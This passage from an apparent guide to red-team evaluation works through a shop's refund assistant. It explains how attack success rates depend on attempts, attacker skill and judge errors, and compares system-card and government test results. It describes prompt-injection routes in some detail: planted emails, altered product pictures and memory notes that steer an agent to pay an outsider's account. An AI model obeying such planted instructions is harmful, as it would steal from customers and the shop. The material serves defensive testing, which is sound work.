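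Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so we can't infer from the 81 per cent figure how current models would do. But tests of published defences have found the same gap between old and new attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which the team adjusted to each defence, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

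According to Nasr and colleagues, testers usually replay a fixed list of known attacks against such defences or run a general-purpose search method that isn't adapted to the defence. A defence can do well on either test by blocking those particular attacks. Nasr and colleagues used automated methods and ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. In every scenario compared, the human attackers succeeded and the fixed attacks failed.

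Their threat model is demanding because they assume the attacker knows how the defence works and has a great deal of computing power, and they ask whether the defence can fail at all, however much the attack costs. The shop only needs attacks to cost more than they earn, so a defence that takes a specialist several days to beat may still be good enough.

This reasoning holds only if each attacker has to repeat the specialist's work. Once someone shares a working attack, other people can copy it without any skill. The scammer in the shop's threat model may have only a free afternoon, but they can use it to try attacks that more capable people have published. The conditions, C, should therefore include access to published attacks.

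A report of an attack success rate should also describe how the testers worked, so that readers can judge whether real attackers could do the same. The shop's testers wrote 200 planted emails and sent each one once, and 12 per cent succeeded. Suppose they spend another week revising the 176 that failed, looking at the assistant's response each time, and get 56 of them to work. The rate is now 40 per cent. The 12 per cent figure estimates how often an outsider succeeds with one try, while the 40 per cent figure estimates how often a patient outsider succeeds if they can see the results. Few real outsiders could see how the assistant responded to a planted email, so the shop may decide that the second threat model gives attackers too much access.

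### Errors by the judge

Attempts and skill change how often attacks really succeed. Judge errors change only the reported rate. As before, α is the true success rate. The judge's true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. With one attempt per goal, the judge reports a success either because there was one and it noticed (TPR × α) or because there was none and it made a mistake (FPR × (1 − α)). Chouldechova and colleagues add the two together:

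expected reported rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Suppose 1 per cent of attacks succeed, and the judge flags 90 per cent of successes and 5 per cent of failures as successful. In 10,000 attempts, 100 succeed and the judge flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 fail, but the judge flags 495 of them. The reported rate is 585 in 10,000, or 5.9 per cent, which is nearly six times the true rate, and about five in six of the reported successes are actually failures.

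The same judge would also hide most of an improvement. If the shop improved its assistant and the true rate fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the reported rate would fall only from 5.9 to 5.1 per cent. On average, the reported rate cannot fall below 5 per cent, because the judge reports a 5 per cent rate even for a system that never fails.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards by rearranging the formula:

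α = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

With the figures above, this gives (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), which is the correct rate of 1 per cent. When successes are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the testers assumed 4 per cent when the real figure was 5, they would estimate a true rate of 2.2 per cent. It is usually better to have a person check the responses that the judge flagged, since these are far fewer than the rest. This removes false alarms but does not find successes that the judge missed.

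The more attempts testers make at each goal, the more likely a judge is to wrongly count at least one as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless responses and its errors are independent, 100 attempts per goal will produce at least one false positive for more than 99 per cent of goals, even if the system never fails. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, this will still happen for about 10 per cent of goals. Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes on similar responses, so the effect is usually smaller, but testers who count a goal as achieved if any of 100 attempts succeeds should confirm each success. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

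Judge errors do not affect all systems equally. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of the responses from each. For the first system, the judge recognises 76 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 16 per cent of failures, which gives an expected reported success rate of 46 per cent. For the second, the corresponding figures are 90 and 30 per cent, which give an expected rate of 60 per cent, so a reader would conclude that the second system was less safe. In practice, one research team noticed that two of its judges often mistook the distinctive way Anthropic's Claude 2.1 responded safely for harm, which rarely happened with other models. The attack method can matter too, since some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense that may lead a model to produce confused text, which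 common judges sometimes count as a success.

Wan and colleagues found that their eight judges gave very different success rates for one model, and that the choice of judge could also reverse a comparison between two models. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 responses by hand, half from each model, and found similar success rates of 4.2 per cent for Llama 2 and 5.0 per cent for Llama 3. A classifier from HarmBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, gave 4.4 per cent for Llama 2 and 1.9 per cent for Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5 per cent for Llama 2 and 7.7 per cent for Llama 3. A paper that used only one of these classifiers could have called either model safer, depending on which classifier it used.

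The two judges made different mistakes. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes the researcher labelled for Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's classifier flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the researcher considered harmless. Most were refusals, often of requests about bombs or other weapons. The classifier was given only the response, and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

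Such errors can also cancel out and leave a believable total. Across both models, OpenAI's classifier flagged 58 responses (5.6 per cent) and the researcher labelled 48 as successes (4.6 per cent), but only 13 responses were on both lists.

Some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of success rather than mistakes. One judge may count any answer that does what the request asked, while another counts only an answer that could plausibly cause harm. A judge's error rates are meaningless until someone writes down the success criteria, s. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, while 23 borrowed one from earlier work and 18 left it to the judge (some did more than one of these). The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When one judge scored responses from 1 to 5, counting every score of 3 or more gave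 a success rate of 4.6 per cent, and counting only 5s gave 1.3 per cent. The human labels came from one person, so they are a useful reference but not definitive.

Commercial teams often rely on scanners, programs that send a large stock of attacks to a model and score the responses automatically. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 categories of attack in Garak, a popular open-source scanner. Most of the judges Garak uses to score responses follow simple rules, such as looking for certain phrases. The researchers ran Garak on three models and had a language model judge the same responses, about 23,000 in total. Garak's judges and the language model disagreed about more than 5 per cent of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and about more than half of responses in six of them.

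To find out which judge was right, Erez and colleagues used another language model as a referee. In the 22 disputed categories, the scanner's own judges matched the referee's verdicts 72 per cent of the time, and the language-model judge matched them 89 per cent of the time. They estimated that reported success rates could shift by up to 33 per cent in either direction depending on the judge. The referee itself matched a person's verdict on 93 per cent of 200 responses, and most of its errors were false alarms.

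Replacing every judge in the scanner added only $5.25 to the cost of a scan, but it was not the best policy because the simple rules did better than their replacements in four of the 22 categories. Replacing only the few worst judges raised accuracy from 72 to about 82 per cent for 15 cents.

Overall accuracy is misleading when successes are rare. A judge that correctly labels 89 per cent of successful attacks and 89 per cent of failed ones would turn a true success rate of 1 per cent into a reported rate of nearly 12 per cent. The shop needs to know how often the judge misses a success and how often it counts a failure as a success, both measured on its own assistant's responses. The script that checks for refunds will rarely be wrong, but the shop has no such script for unsafe advice about a faulty battery.

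### Attack rates in system cards

Developers publish many of their own attack success rates in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the number of attempts alongside its main prompt-injection rates. Two of its tests come from the security firm Gray Swan. One uses 37 scenarios to replay 1,804 attacks that people submitted to public contests. The other gives an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1 and an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, both with extended reasoning turned on. The "probes" are an extra safeguard that checks what the model reads for planted instructions.

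| Test | What counts | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest attacks | One attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Contest attacks | Any of 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Automated attacker, no probes | Share of all attempts | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Automated attacker, no probes | Scenarios with any success in 200 | 31 of 40 (78%) | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| Automated attacker, with probes | Share of all attempts | 2.05% | 0.39% |
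| Automated attacker, with probes | Scenarios with any success in 200 | 18 of 40 (45%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |

All these figures are attack success rates for the same two models, and someone could quote any of them alone. The table gives some support to both "Fable 5.1 resists 99.9 per cent of attacks" and "attackers break Fable 5.1 in three-quarters of scenarios".

Fable 5.1 was more robust than Opus 5 against the contest attacks but less robust against the automated attacker. The size of the gap also depends on whether success is counted per attempt or per scenario. Without probes, the automated attacker succeeded about three and a half times as often per attempt against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5, but it broke only four more scenarios. The scenarios differed in difficulty. If every attempt against Fable 5.1 had a 9.26 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts at each scenario would have been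 enough to break all 40, but nine were never broken.

Anthropic describes the automated test's threat model as deliberately permissive. The attacker can practise on the test scenarios and try many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with each attempt. But Gray Swan trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against the new ones, so an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might have done better.

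An attack success rate can also describe more than one model. In the contest test, a safety classifier sometimes passed a request from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. This happened in 23 per cent of runs and in about half of the coding runs. The published figure therefore describes a system of two models and a classifier, although Anthropic found nearly identical success rates whichever model answered.

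Small differences in these tables may be chance. For Claude Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning, the automated attacker broke 4 of 40 scenarios when the probes were off and 7 when they were on. The safeguard is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. The share of successful attempts rose from 0.15 to 0.20 per cent, a difference of about four successes in 8,000 attempts.

Rates with the same name can also change between cards. In July, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, contest attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts. In the September card, the rate for the same model and number of attempts was 4.8 per cent. By then Gray Swan's benchmark had new scenarios and hundreds of new attacks, and the runs included the switch to an older model. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8 to 6.5 per cent for the same reasons.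 Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0 per cent with the July figure for Opus 5 would give a twofold difference instead of the nearly fivefold one in the September figures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated two days after Anthropic's, organises its tests differently, with separate sections for static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. A static test uses attacks written in advance, and a multi-turn test gives the attacker several messages in one conversation. The October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections for multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection but none for static jailbreaks. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) included threat modelling among its safeguards, with a section on biological and chemical threats.

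OpenAI's headings describe the form of the attack, while Anthropic's main prompt-injection results specify how many attempts the attacker gets (1, 10, 15 or 200). Neither can be inferred from the other. A multi-turn attacker, for example, might get one conversation per goal or a hundred, and might or might not have practised on the model. Comparing an OpenAI rate with an Anthropic one requires establishing these details for both. The September comparison is also becoming outdated, because Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

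Press comparisons sometimes combine results from different tests. VentureBeat, a technology news site, published a table of red-teaming results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and two OpenAI models. It lists attack success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7 per cent at one attempt and 0 per cent at 200. No single test could produce both figures, because an attacker with 200 attempts does at least as well as an attacker with one. According to the article, the first figure comes from a coding test and the second from a test in which the model operated a computer. The table also puts Opus 4.5's 4.7 per cent, which is for planted instructions, in the same row as 5 to 6 per cent for o1, an OpenAI model that was tested on whether it would produce harmful text or malicious code.

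### What must stay fixed

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. First, the rates must estimate comparable quantities, which rules out comparing one attempt with the best of 392. Second, each rate must be a good estimate of its quantity, which requires goals that represent the threat model and a judge whose errors do not favour one side. If either condition fails, neither a statistical test nor a larger sample can make the comparison valid.

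If the shop wanted to compare two versions of its assistant for resistance to planted emails, it could fix the following before testing.

| What to hold fixed | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Success criteria | Money reaches the outsider's account |
| Goals | The same 200 refunds for both versions |
| Attempts and aggregation rule | Ten emails per goal; any success counts |
| Attacker | The same two testers, with three days per version; they may revise emails after seeing the result |
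| System | The same tools, instructions and guardrails, except for the change being tested |
| Judge | A script that checks the accounts; a person reviews the same number of verdicts from each version |

With adaptive attacks, the testers should spend the same effort on each version rather than reuse the same attack text. If they spend three days refining emails against the first version and then send the same emails to the second, the first will probably look worse because the emails suit its weaknesses. Gray Swan's contests have this problem. Models targeted in a contest usually do worse on the attacks collected from it, so Anthropic now reports results only for models that were not targets. The shop's testers should develop new attacks for each version. Since they will learn something from whichever version they attack first, they should start with one version for half the goals and with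 the other for the rest.

The shop should also record every attempt, with the response and the verdict, instead of only the final rate. Chouldechova and colleagues often could not tell from a paper or its released code how the researchers had calculated success. They had to run new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyze. With a complete log, the shop could later calculate what its rate would have been with one attempt instead of ten, or with a different judge.

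Published attack success rates are rarely measured under identical conditions, but they can sometimes still be compared. Suppose one supplier reports that attackers met 5 per cent of goals when any of ten attempts counted, and another reports 8 per cent with a single attempt. If everything else is the same, the second model is weaker, because nine more attempts could not lower its rate. If the first supplier had reported 8 per cent after ten attempts and the second 5 per cent after one, the buyer would have to run the missing attempts itself to tell which model was weaker.

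## Which tests matter when choosing a model

When the shop is choosing from a shortlist of models, it has not yet built the order database link or the refund function. Its testers can only send each model text, give it imitation tools and see how it responds. A serious weakness still takes the least work to address at this stage, because changing models later means testing the whole assistant again.

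### What testers can learn from a model alone

Testers can check five things at this stage. One concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its answers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while customers can use a closed model only through an online service.

| Test | What the testers do | What counts against the model | What they still don't know |
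|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Ask for things the assistant should never produce, first plainly and then with published jailbreaks | A usable answer | Whether the finished assistant's filters would stop it |
| Resistance to planted instructions | Have the model work through a simulated inbox that contains attackers' emails | It starts on the attacker's task | Whether the shop's refund function would carry the task out |
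| Leakage | Put an invented address and discount code in the model's instructions, then try to extract them | Either one appears in a reply | Which real records the assistant will be able to see |
| Over-refusal | Send harmless customer questions, including some that sound dangerous | It declines, or answers too vaguely to help | How many customers will give up and how many will phone |
| Removable safeguards | Find out whether the developer has published the weights | Anyone can alter a copy | Whether the shop's attackers would use one |

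To test how models handle planted instructions, testers can use a standard harness such as AgentDojo, which supplies a simulated inbox and imitation tools. If a model tries to transfer money, the harness records the attempt and no money moves. The scores are comparable because every candidate gets the same inbox and tools, but the attacks also have to be strong enough to separate the candidates. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models in a public contest were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. Attacks collected from less robust models could therefore make several robust candidates look equally safe.

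Testers should measure refusal and over-refusal together. A model that refuses every message containing the word "bomb" would score well on requests about weapons, but it would also refuse a customer who asks whether they can take a bath bomb on a plane.

Testing with invented data, such as a made-up address, makes leakage easy to score because a script can search the model's replies for it. The script will miss an address that the model has translated or paraphrased, so a person should also read a sample of the replies.

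### What has to wait for the assembled assistant

None of these tests covers the permissions the shop gives the model. A model that obeys a planted email does little damage if the refund function pays only the card used for the order, but even a more resistant model could do far more if the function pays any account it is given.

The test harness also lacks company data. Its emails are short and tidy, while the shop's real inbox contains forwarded chains, photographs and complaints that run to forty messages. The shop has not yet chosen its filters and has no real users.

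These gaps can change which of two models ranks higher, as well as their scores. *Mind the Gap* found that a model can have different weaknesses inside an agent than on its own. A poor result at this stage is a reason to drop a candidate or budget for extra protection. If a candidate does well, it stays on the shortlist, but the shop still has to test the assembled system.

### Government assessments of DeepSeek and GLM models

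A small shop could not build all these tests itself, but it can read the ones that governments publish. Many of the most detailed come from CAISI, the US centre that measured how much new attacks raised hijacking rates. According to NIST, its parent agency, the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name, which it took after the federal government decided to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The assessments below appeared under the name CAISI.

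In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. It found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

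A buyer needs the rates behind a ratio like the first one, because a twelvefold difference could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent, or 60 per cent against 5 per cent. The shop might be able to manage a rate of 12 per cent by capping refunds, but probably not a rate of 60 per cent.

The announcement also had a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to argue that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous". This purpose doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the centre has since published some results that favour a Chinese model.

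Those results are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. To test resistance to planted instructions, CAISI gave each model a simulated workspace and hid attacks in its emails, calendar entries and documents. The attacks pursued four malicious tasks. For each combination of model, task and hiding place, the testers tried 31 public attacks on practice scenarios, then used the best one on new scenarios, as a real attacker might. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

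An automated attacker that tailored its attacks to each model was more successful than the public attacks. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of tailored attacks than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models. This test used only one malicious task, hidden in one place, so it is a weaker basis for ranking models. It does show that a perfect score against public attacks does not guarantee resistance to tailored ones.

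In CAISI's refusal tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, even when testers added a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that asked it to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent such help when the request is not overtly malicious. A government worried about cyberattacks would care most about the exploit tasks, and the shop about the tests with planted emails.

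The set-up affects what a buyer can conclude. In the security tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them. It ran the open-weight models on its own servers with no added filters, as a buyer who downloads them would. This compares the products fairly as supplied, but it can't show which underlying model is more robust. The results also don't cover GLM-5.2 as sold through Z.ai's own online service, which CAISI did not test. For the capability tests in the same assessment, CAISI switched the American models' filters off to measure the most the models could do.

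Buyers also care about capability and price, and reports of these can be just as hard to reconcile. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent, at roughly half the running cost. CAISI judged its overall capability to be nearer to that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2. The developer's choice of benchmarks can explain such a gap. When CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, the model matched rivals about two months old by DeepSeek's own figures, but only one about eight months old on the tests CAISI had committed to in advance.

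That assessment covered capability and cost. CAISI's December 2025 assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability, censorship and adoption. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. None of the three tested resistance to planted instructions, so the shop could not learn about its highest-ranked risk from them.

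Other organisations fill some of the gaps. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's built-in safeguards 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area they tested, including cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged.

Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. Their attacks differed from CAISI's, so we can't tell from the two sets of results whether GLM-5.3 is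 easier to misuse than GLM-5.2.

The US government has begun to bring this kind of testing into its own purchasing. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles procurement for federal agencies. It covers USAi, a platform where, according to GSA, government employees can try models before their agencies decide what to buy. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says CAISI will help agencies evaluate performance, security and functionality in their real workflows, and develop guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. Testing in real workflows would cover much of what a harness leaves out, but the announcement describes plans and gives no example of a purchase that testing changed.

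### What published weights change

CAISI warns that however well an open-weight model resists jailbreaks, users who run it themselves can alter its weights so that it stops refusing. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

A criminal who removes the safeguards from a private copy of the model does not change the copy that answers the shop's customers, but can use the private copy to practice attacks. In the shop's threat model for planted instructions, an outsider could email the shop but could not see how the assistant responded. If the shop chooses an open-weight model and the outsider finds out which one, they can test thousands of emails on their own copy and send only the best. The shop should add that access to the conditions, C, and give its testers the same access.

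Hosting the model would also give the shop more work. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and red teaming among the jobs an organisation takes on when it hosts its own model. The shop should include the cost of these jobs when it compares prices.

### Scale AI's comparison of cyber misuse

In September 2026 Scale AI sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, such as finding targets and stealing data, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the responses and recorded a violation when one was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44 per cent of the prompts.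 Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, and the two best were under 1 per cent.

The judge's errors are unlikely to explain all of that gap. Two models scored under 1 per cent, so the judge wrongly flagged no more than about 1 per cent of their harmless responses. But it could make more errors on a model that answers more often, because refusals are usually easy to classify and answers include more borderline text.

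Each prompt was a single message, but Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model the way attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code. GLM-5.2's results support this recommendation, since it refused most of CAISI's single requests but none of the longer exploit tasks. Scale also sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so it benefits if buyers believe models differ widely and need expert examination.

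Scale's scoring method may be more useful to the shop than its results. Graders score the user's request before they see the response, then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. A response that provides a working scanner for software flaws is rated medium if the user wanted to check their own code, and critical if the user named a victim. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. To test for this, Scale writes four versions of a request on the same topic and checks whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. The shop could do the same for refunds, with messages ranging from a polite question about the policy to an openly false claim.

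The 44 per cent figure matters little to the shop's choice, because none of its four threat models involves writing malware. A model that scored under 1 per cent might still follow instructions in a planted email.

### Two candidates that swap places

Suppose the shop has two finalists, Model A and Model B. Its testers put the refund policy in each model's instructions and connect an imitation refund function. First they play a malicious customer who asks for refunds the policy forbids. Then they plant instructions in a simulated inbox and count how often the model tries to pay an outsider. They also send each model 10,000 old customer questions and count how many it wrongly refuses to answer.

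| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer obtains a refund | 4 of 200 (2%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Planted email redirects a refund | 30 of 200 (15%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Model wrongly refuses an ordinary question | 20 of 10,000 (0.2%) | 50 of 10,000 (0.5%) |

The malicious customer succeeds four times as often against Model B as against Model A, while the planted email succeeds five times as often against Model A as against Model B. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, though smaller ones would take more prompts to confirm. The average attack success rate is 8.5 per cent for A and 5.5 per cent for B, but this is a fair comparison only if the shop faces both attacks equally often and loses the same amount from each successful attack.

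The shop can instead use its earlier estimates of 45 attempts at false refunds a day, costing £40 each if they succeed, and 5 planted emails a day. It guesses that a successful planted email would cost £1,000 on average, including any repeats on other orders. Each wrongful refusal costs about £1 in staff time to fix, and there are 49,950 ordinary conversations a day.

| Estimated daily cost | Model A | Model B |
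|---|---|---|
| False refunds | £36 | £144 |
| Planted emails | £750 | £150 |
| Wrongful refusals | £100 | £250 |
| Total | £886 | £544 |

Model B costs less overall, but mostly because the shop guessed that each successful planted email costs £1,000. Model A saves £258 a day on false refunds and wrongful refusals, while Model B prevents 0.6 successful planted emails a day (12 per cent of 5). The two models therefore cost the same if each successful email costs £258 ÷ 0.6, or £430. The shop needs to decide only whether the true figure is above or below £430, which is easier than estimating it exactly. A shop with the same customers but an assistant that never reads outside email should choose Model A.

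The rates come from testing models without the rest of the assistant, so the totals are useful for comparing candidates but not for forecasting losses. The totals also leave out harm that the shop cannot easily price, such as a leaked home address. Because the shop has decided to put serious and irreversible harm first, it should set a limit on such harm before it adds up costs. For example, it could reject any model that reveals a customer's address in more than 2 of 200 planted-email tests, and compare costs only among the remaining models.

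### When a guardrail makes up for a weaker model

The shop might prefer Model A for other reasons, such as price, and hope that a filter will stop the planted emails. If the filter stops 80 per cent of the emails that would have fooled Model A, the success rate falls from 15 to 3 per cent, the same as Model B's. But the filter's supplier probably measured its 80 per cent figure on all planted emails, including crude ones that Model A would have ignored. If the filter stops only 20 per cent of the emails that would have fooled Model A, the rate falls only to 12 per cent. The shop has to test the model and filter together to find the actual rate.

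It also has to count the filter's mistakes. A filter that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of ordinary conversations would stop about 500 customers a day, twice as many as Model B wrongly refuses.

In Anthropic's September results, a guardrail made up for a less robust model. Claude Fable 5.1 with the extra probes on withstood the automated attacker in more scenarios than Claude Opus 5 did without them, although Opus 5 is the more resistant of the two to that attacker. Opus 5 did better still with the probes on, so a buyer who could afford it had a reason to choose it.

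A weaker model is a sound choice when something outside the model can reliably check the harmful action. To prevent false refunds, for example, an ordinary program can check before any payment that the order exists and that the courier has not recorded a delivery. The program doesn't use the customer's story, so a more persuasive story doesn't change the result. With this check, the shop can tolerate much of Model B's 8 per cent failure rate with malicious customers, though staff will still need to examine claims that the courier's records are wrong.

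A guardrail is a poor substitute when it would have to assess the situation as well as the model does. To catch bad advice about a damaged battery, for example, a filter would have to distinguish it from good advice. Relying on a filter that its supplier has tested only against old attacks is also risky, as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks showed. The shop would therefore benefit most from a model that is strong where outside checks are weak, which is another reason to prefer Model B.

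## Which tests matter for the assembled system before release

The shop chose Model B, which had tried to pay an outsider in only 6 of 200 tests with planted emails (3 per cent). After the shop connected the model to the inbox, the order database and the refund function, planted emails led to payouts in 24 of 200 tests (12 per cent). The model was the same in both sets of tests, but the original test harness had shown it each email separately, under the sender's name. The shop's software joins all the emails about an order into one block of text and drops the senders' names, so the model could not distinguish an outsider's message from the customer's.

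No test of the model alone could have found that fault, because it was in the shop's software. Models and software also affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, attacked online shopping agents built from two agent programs (NanoBrowser and BrowserUse) and two models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the success rate of planted instructions from 42 to 69 per cent in NanoBrowser, but only from 53 to 54 per cent in BrowserUse. Someone who had tested only the models could not have predicted that difference, although the rates themselves are out of date because both models are now old.

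### Mapping inputs to actions

Before attacking the assistant, the testers list everything it reads and who can write each item.

| What the assistant reads | Who can write it | What checks it first |
|---|---|---|
| The newest email in a case | Anyone with an email account | The filter for abusive messages |
| Earlier and forwarded emails in the case | Anyone who has emailed about the order | The same filter, when each email arrived |
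| Photographs and attachments | Whoever sent the email | Nothing |
| The order record, including the gift message | The customer who placed the order | Nothing |
| The courier's delivery notes | The courier's staff | Nothing |
| Saved notes about the customer | The assistant, from earlier conversations | Nothing |
| The refund policy and standing instructions | The shop's staff | A manager |

The map should include only the access attackers would really have. In StakeBench, a collection of attacks built by Wang and colleagues, for example, attackers can change what a real reviewer or seller could, such as reviews, star ratings and product details, but not the agent's standing instructions or the website itself.

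Pictures belong in the pre-release tests even when the assistant mostly handles text. In a small StakeBench experiment, agents chose between three packs of the same drink. The researchers then added false promotional claims to the picture of the least popular pack and left the text on the page unchanged. Agents chose that pack 77 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent.

The people who built the assistant may forget some of its inputs. To find them, testers can put a different made-up word in every field that an outsider can fill in, run some ordinary cases, and search the logged model inputs for those words. If the word from the gift message field appears, the model reads gift messages, even if the design documents don't list them as an input.

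The testers then list what the assistant can do.

| Action | Who pays if it goes wrong | What limits it outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the customer | The customer, or anyone whose details are in the reply | The filter for home addresses |
| Look up an order | The customer whose order it is | Nothing |
| Refund the card used for the order | The shop | The price of the order |
| Refund a different account | The customer, then the shop when it pays again | The price of the order |
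| Change a delivery address | The customer | Nothing |
| Save a note for later conversations | Whoever the later conversation concerns | Nothing |

The assistant has seven inputs and six actions, which makes 42 paths from something it reads to something it does. Six of them start from text that only staff can write, so they belong in a test of attacks by dishonest employees. The testers' 200 planted emails all tested only one of the other 36 paths, from earlier emails in a case to a refund into a different account.

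Ten attempts on each of the 36 paths would take 360 tests. That is enough to find paths where attacks usually succeed, but too few to show that the rest are secure. The testers should therefore spend any remaining time on paths that end in serious and irreversible harm, such as a leaked address.

Some attacks use two paths in a row. An outsider's email on Monday might lead the assistant to save a note that the customer has a new bank account, and on Thursday the assistant might read that note and pay the account. Testers who clear the assistant's memory after every conversation, as a model-only harness usually does, will never see the payment, so they need some tests that run over several conversations.

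### Recording how far each attack gets

The testers should record how far each attack got as well as whether it succeeded. Suppose the shop makes two repairs after the first test. Its software now keeps the senders' names, and the refund function pays only the card used for the order. The testers write 200 new emails, spending as long on them as on the first set.

| Stage | First version | After the repairs |
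|---|---|---|
| Planted emails sent | 200 | 200 |
| Emails that reached the model | 200 | 200 |
| Model tried to pay the outsider | 30 | 8 |
| Refund function paid | 24 | 0 |

In the first version, the refund function blocked six payments because they were larger than the price of the order. After the repairs, the attack success rate fell from 12 per cent to zero, but the model still obeyed 8 of the 200 emails, and only one check stopped those attacks. The shop may later relax that check because some customers' cards expire before their refund arrives. If it does, some of these attacks will work again. A manager who saw only the final rate would have no reason to expect this.

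Recording each stage also shows when an attack failed only because the assistant was not competent enough. Wang and colleagues found that attacks meant to make an agent buy a particular product succeeded 71 per cent of the time when the agent began at the shop's home page and 97 per cent of the time when it began at the planted instruction. The transcripts suggest that most of the difference came from runs in which the agent got lost before it reached the instruction. Making an agent more competent can therefore raise the attack success rate, even if the agent is no more likely to obey planted text once it reads it.

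The testers should include requests that resemble the assistant's normal work. In StakeBench, instructions to buy a rival product of the kind the customer wanted succeeded 71 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the agent program. The rate was about 30 per cent when the product came from another category. A planted request to send a refund to a new account is close to what the shop's assistant normally does, so it is a harder test than a request to write malware.

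### When minor flaws combine

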